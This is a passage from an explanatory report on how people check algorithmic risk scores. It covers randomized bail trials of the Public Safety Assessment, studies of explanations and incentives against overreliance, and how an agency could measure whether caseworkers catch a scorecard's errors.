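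Later work is less uniform. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider whether people use simplicity as a cue when they are unsure of the probabilities, for example because they assume that diseases are rare. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, point out that simple explanations generally have a higher prior probability but often account for the data less well. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found a strong preference for simple explanations when one or two causes explained two separate effects. The preference was modest when they explained one effect, and it reversed under another causal structure.

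None of these experiments involved predictive models, so they only suggest how someone might respond to a scorecard. "He missed two court dates, so he'll miss the next one" is a short and satisfying reason, and a caseworker may find it more convincing than the record justifies. Lombrozo's last result suggests that it may help to show her the relevant figure next to the reason, such as the share of people with two missed dates who came to court the next time.

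### A public risk score in front of a judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is very similar to the agency's scorecard. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record to score the risks of missing court and of a new arrest, and its formula is public. Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested it on real decisions in Wisconsin (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). In randomly selected cases, a judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation before deciding on release. In the other cases, the judge decided without them. The researchers knew of no earlier trial of this kind for algorithmic risk scores in criminal justice.

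They found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It is hard to tell whether the few changes were improvements, because the court files don't show how someone would have behaved under a decision the judge didn't make.

Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose the judge sees the score in 1,000 cases and doesn't see it in another 1,000. Without the score, she releases 700 people without bail, and 560 of them behave well. With it, she releases 720, and 580 behave well. Because the cases were assigned at random, the number of people who would behave well if released without bail should be about the same in both groups. The judge therefore imposed needless bail on about 20 fewer people when she had the score, although we don't know the total for either group. In both groups, 140 of the people she released behaved badly, so the additional releases didn't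 increase misconduct.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and others, 2024) compares bail decisions made by a judge alone, a judge with recommendations from an algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and the algorithm alone. The PSA recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Replacing the judge with the PSA, or with a large language model, made classification worse.

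This differs from the apartment experiments, in which people would have done better to accept the model's predictions. A likely reason is that judges know things about a case that a nine-item score leaves out, while the online participants knew little about apartments beyond what was on the screen. The trial shows that giving a professional a short public score may change very little, but it can't show whether the PSA's readability helped or hurt, since no judge received an equally accurate score with its formula hidden.

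*Triage Score* (2026) extends the same approach to Utah, using data from a second randomized trial of the PSA. When comparing the three systems, it adjusts for all the information available to the judges, including written statements of probable cause. A judge may impose bail for a reason that appears only in such a statement, and a comparison that ignored the statement could mistake the effect of what the judge read for an effect of the score.

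### Recent attempts to improve checking

Newer experiments have tried to help people rely on a model only when it is right. In *From Text to Trust*, people received a model's advice while predicting either a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some also saw analyses written by a language model, either one at a time or all at once. The analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

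That result is fairly typical. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) describes the record of explanations and similar aids as mixed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work in which explanations led people to defer blindly, as well as a 2025 systematic review that found underreliance more common than overreliance. It also cites a 2019 experiment in which teams did better when people had an accurate picture of a model's strengths and weaknesses, even though the model was no more accurate. An agency can tell caseworkers when a model fails without explaining how it calculates its outputs.

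In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), incentives that adapted during the task reduced overreliance and improved the decisions people made with a model. Fixed incentives led some people to chase the reward at the expense of good decisions. This suggests that part of the overreliance in online experiments comes from how researchers pay participants. In the apartment experiments, participants got between $1 and $2.50 regardless of how well they did, so checking carefully earned them no extra money.

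The most encouraging result comes from a task close to real legal work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. People working alone did worse than the AI assistant on every legal requirement they checked. People working with the assistant generally did better than either alone. They caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations, so h was above one half.

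A reviewer in that study could probably check a recommendation against the documents, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will come to court next month. The agency should therefore expect a lower h for forecasts than for claims about a file, however legible its model is. It might raise h by asking caseworkers to check the facts behind a flag, such as whether the court recorded a missed date by mistake, before they judge the flag.

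### From online participants to caseworkers

Online participants usually see a few dozen cases at most, with every relevant fact on one screen, but a caseworker can phone the defendant or ask a colleague. The main argument for legibility depends on this kind of outside knowledge, and the apartment and demand experiments gave participants very little of it. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much a legible model helps a professional.

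Other differences put the professional at a disadvantage. She may have hundreds of outputs to check and little time for each. The business school IESE reports that most managers at the fashion retailer Zara were more likely to depart from a pricing tool's recommendations when they had too many to check. Zara later gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue from their decisions, and those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. A caseworker gets slower and less complete feedback, because her own visit may change the outcome she was trying to predict.

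The agency could measure h and f itself by giving caseworkers closed cases with the outcomes hidden and deciding at random whether each caseworker sees the scorecard's points or only its flags. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an h of 0.40 and one of 0.30, it would need about 350 wrong outputs in each group. Because the scorecard is wrong 30% of the time, each group would need roughly 1,200 cases, and more if only a few caseworkers take part, since one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Closed files would leave out anything a caseworker might have learned from a phone call, so the test could underestimate how many mistakes caseworkers would catch in practice.
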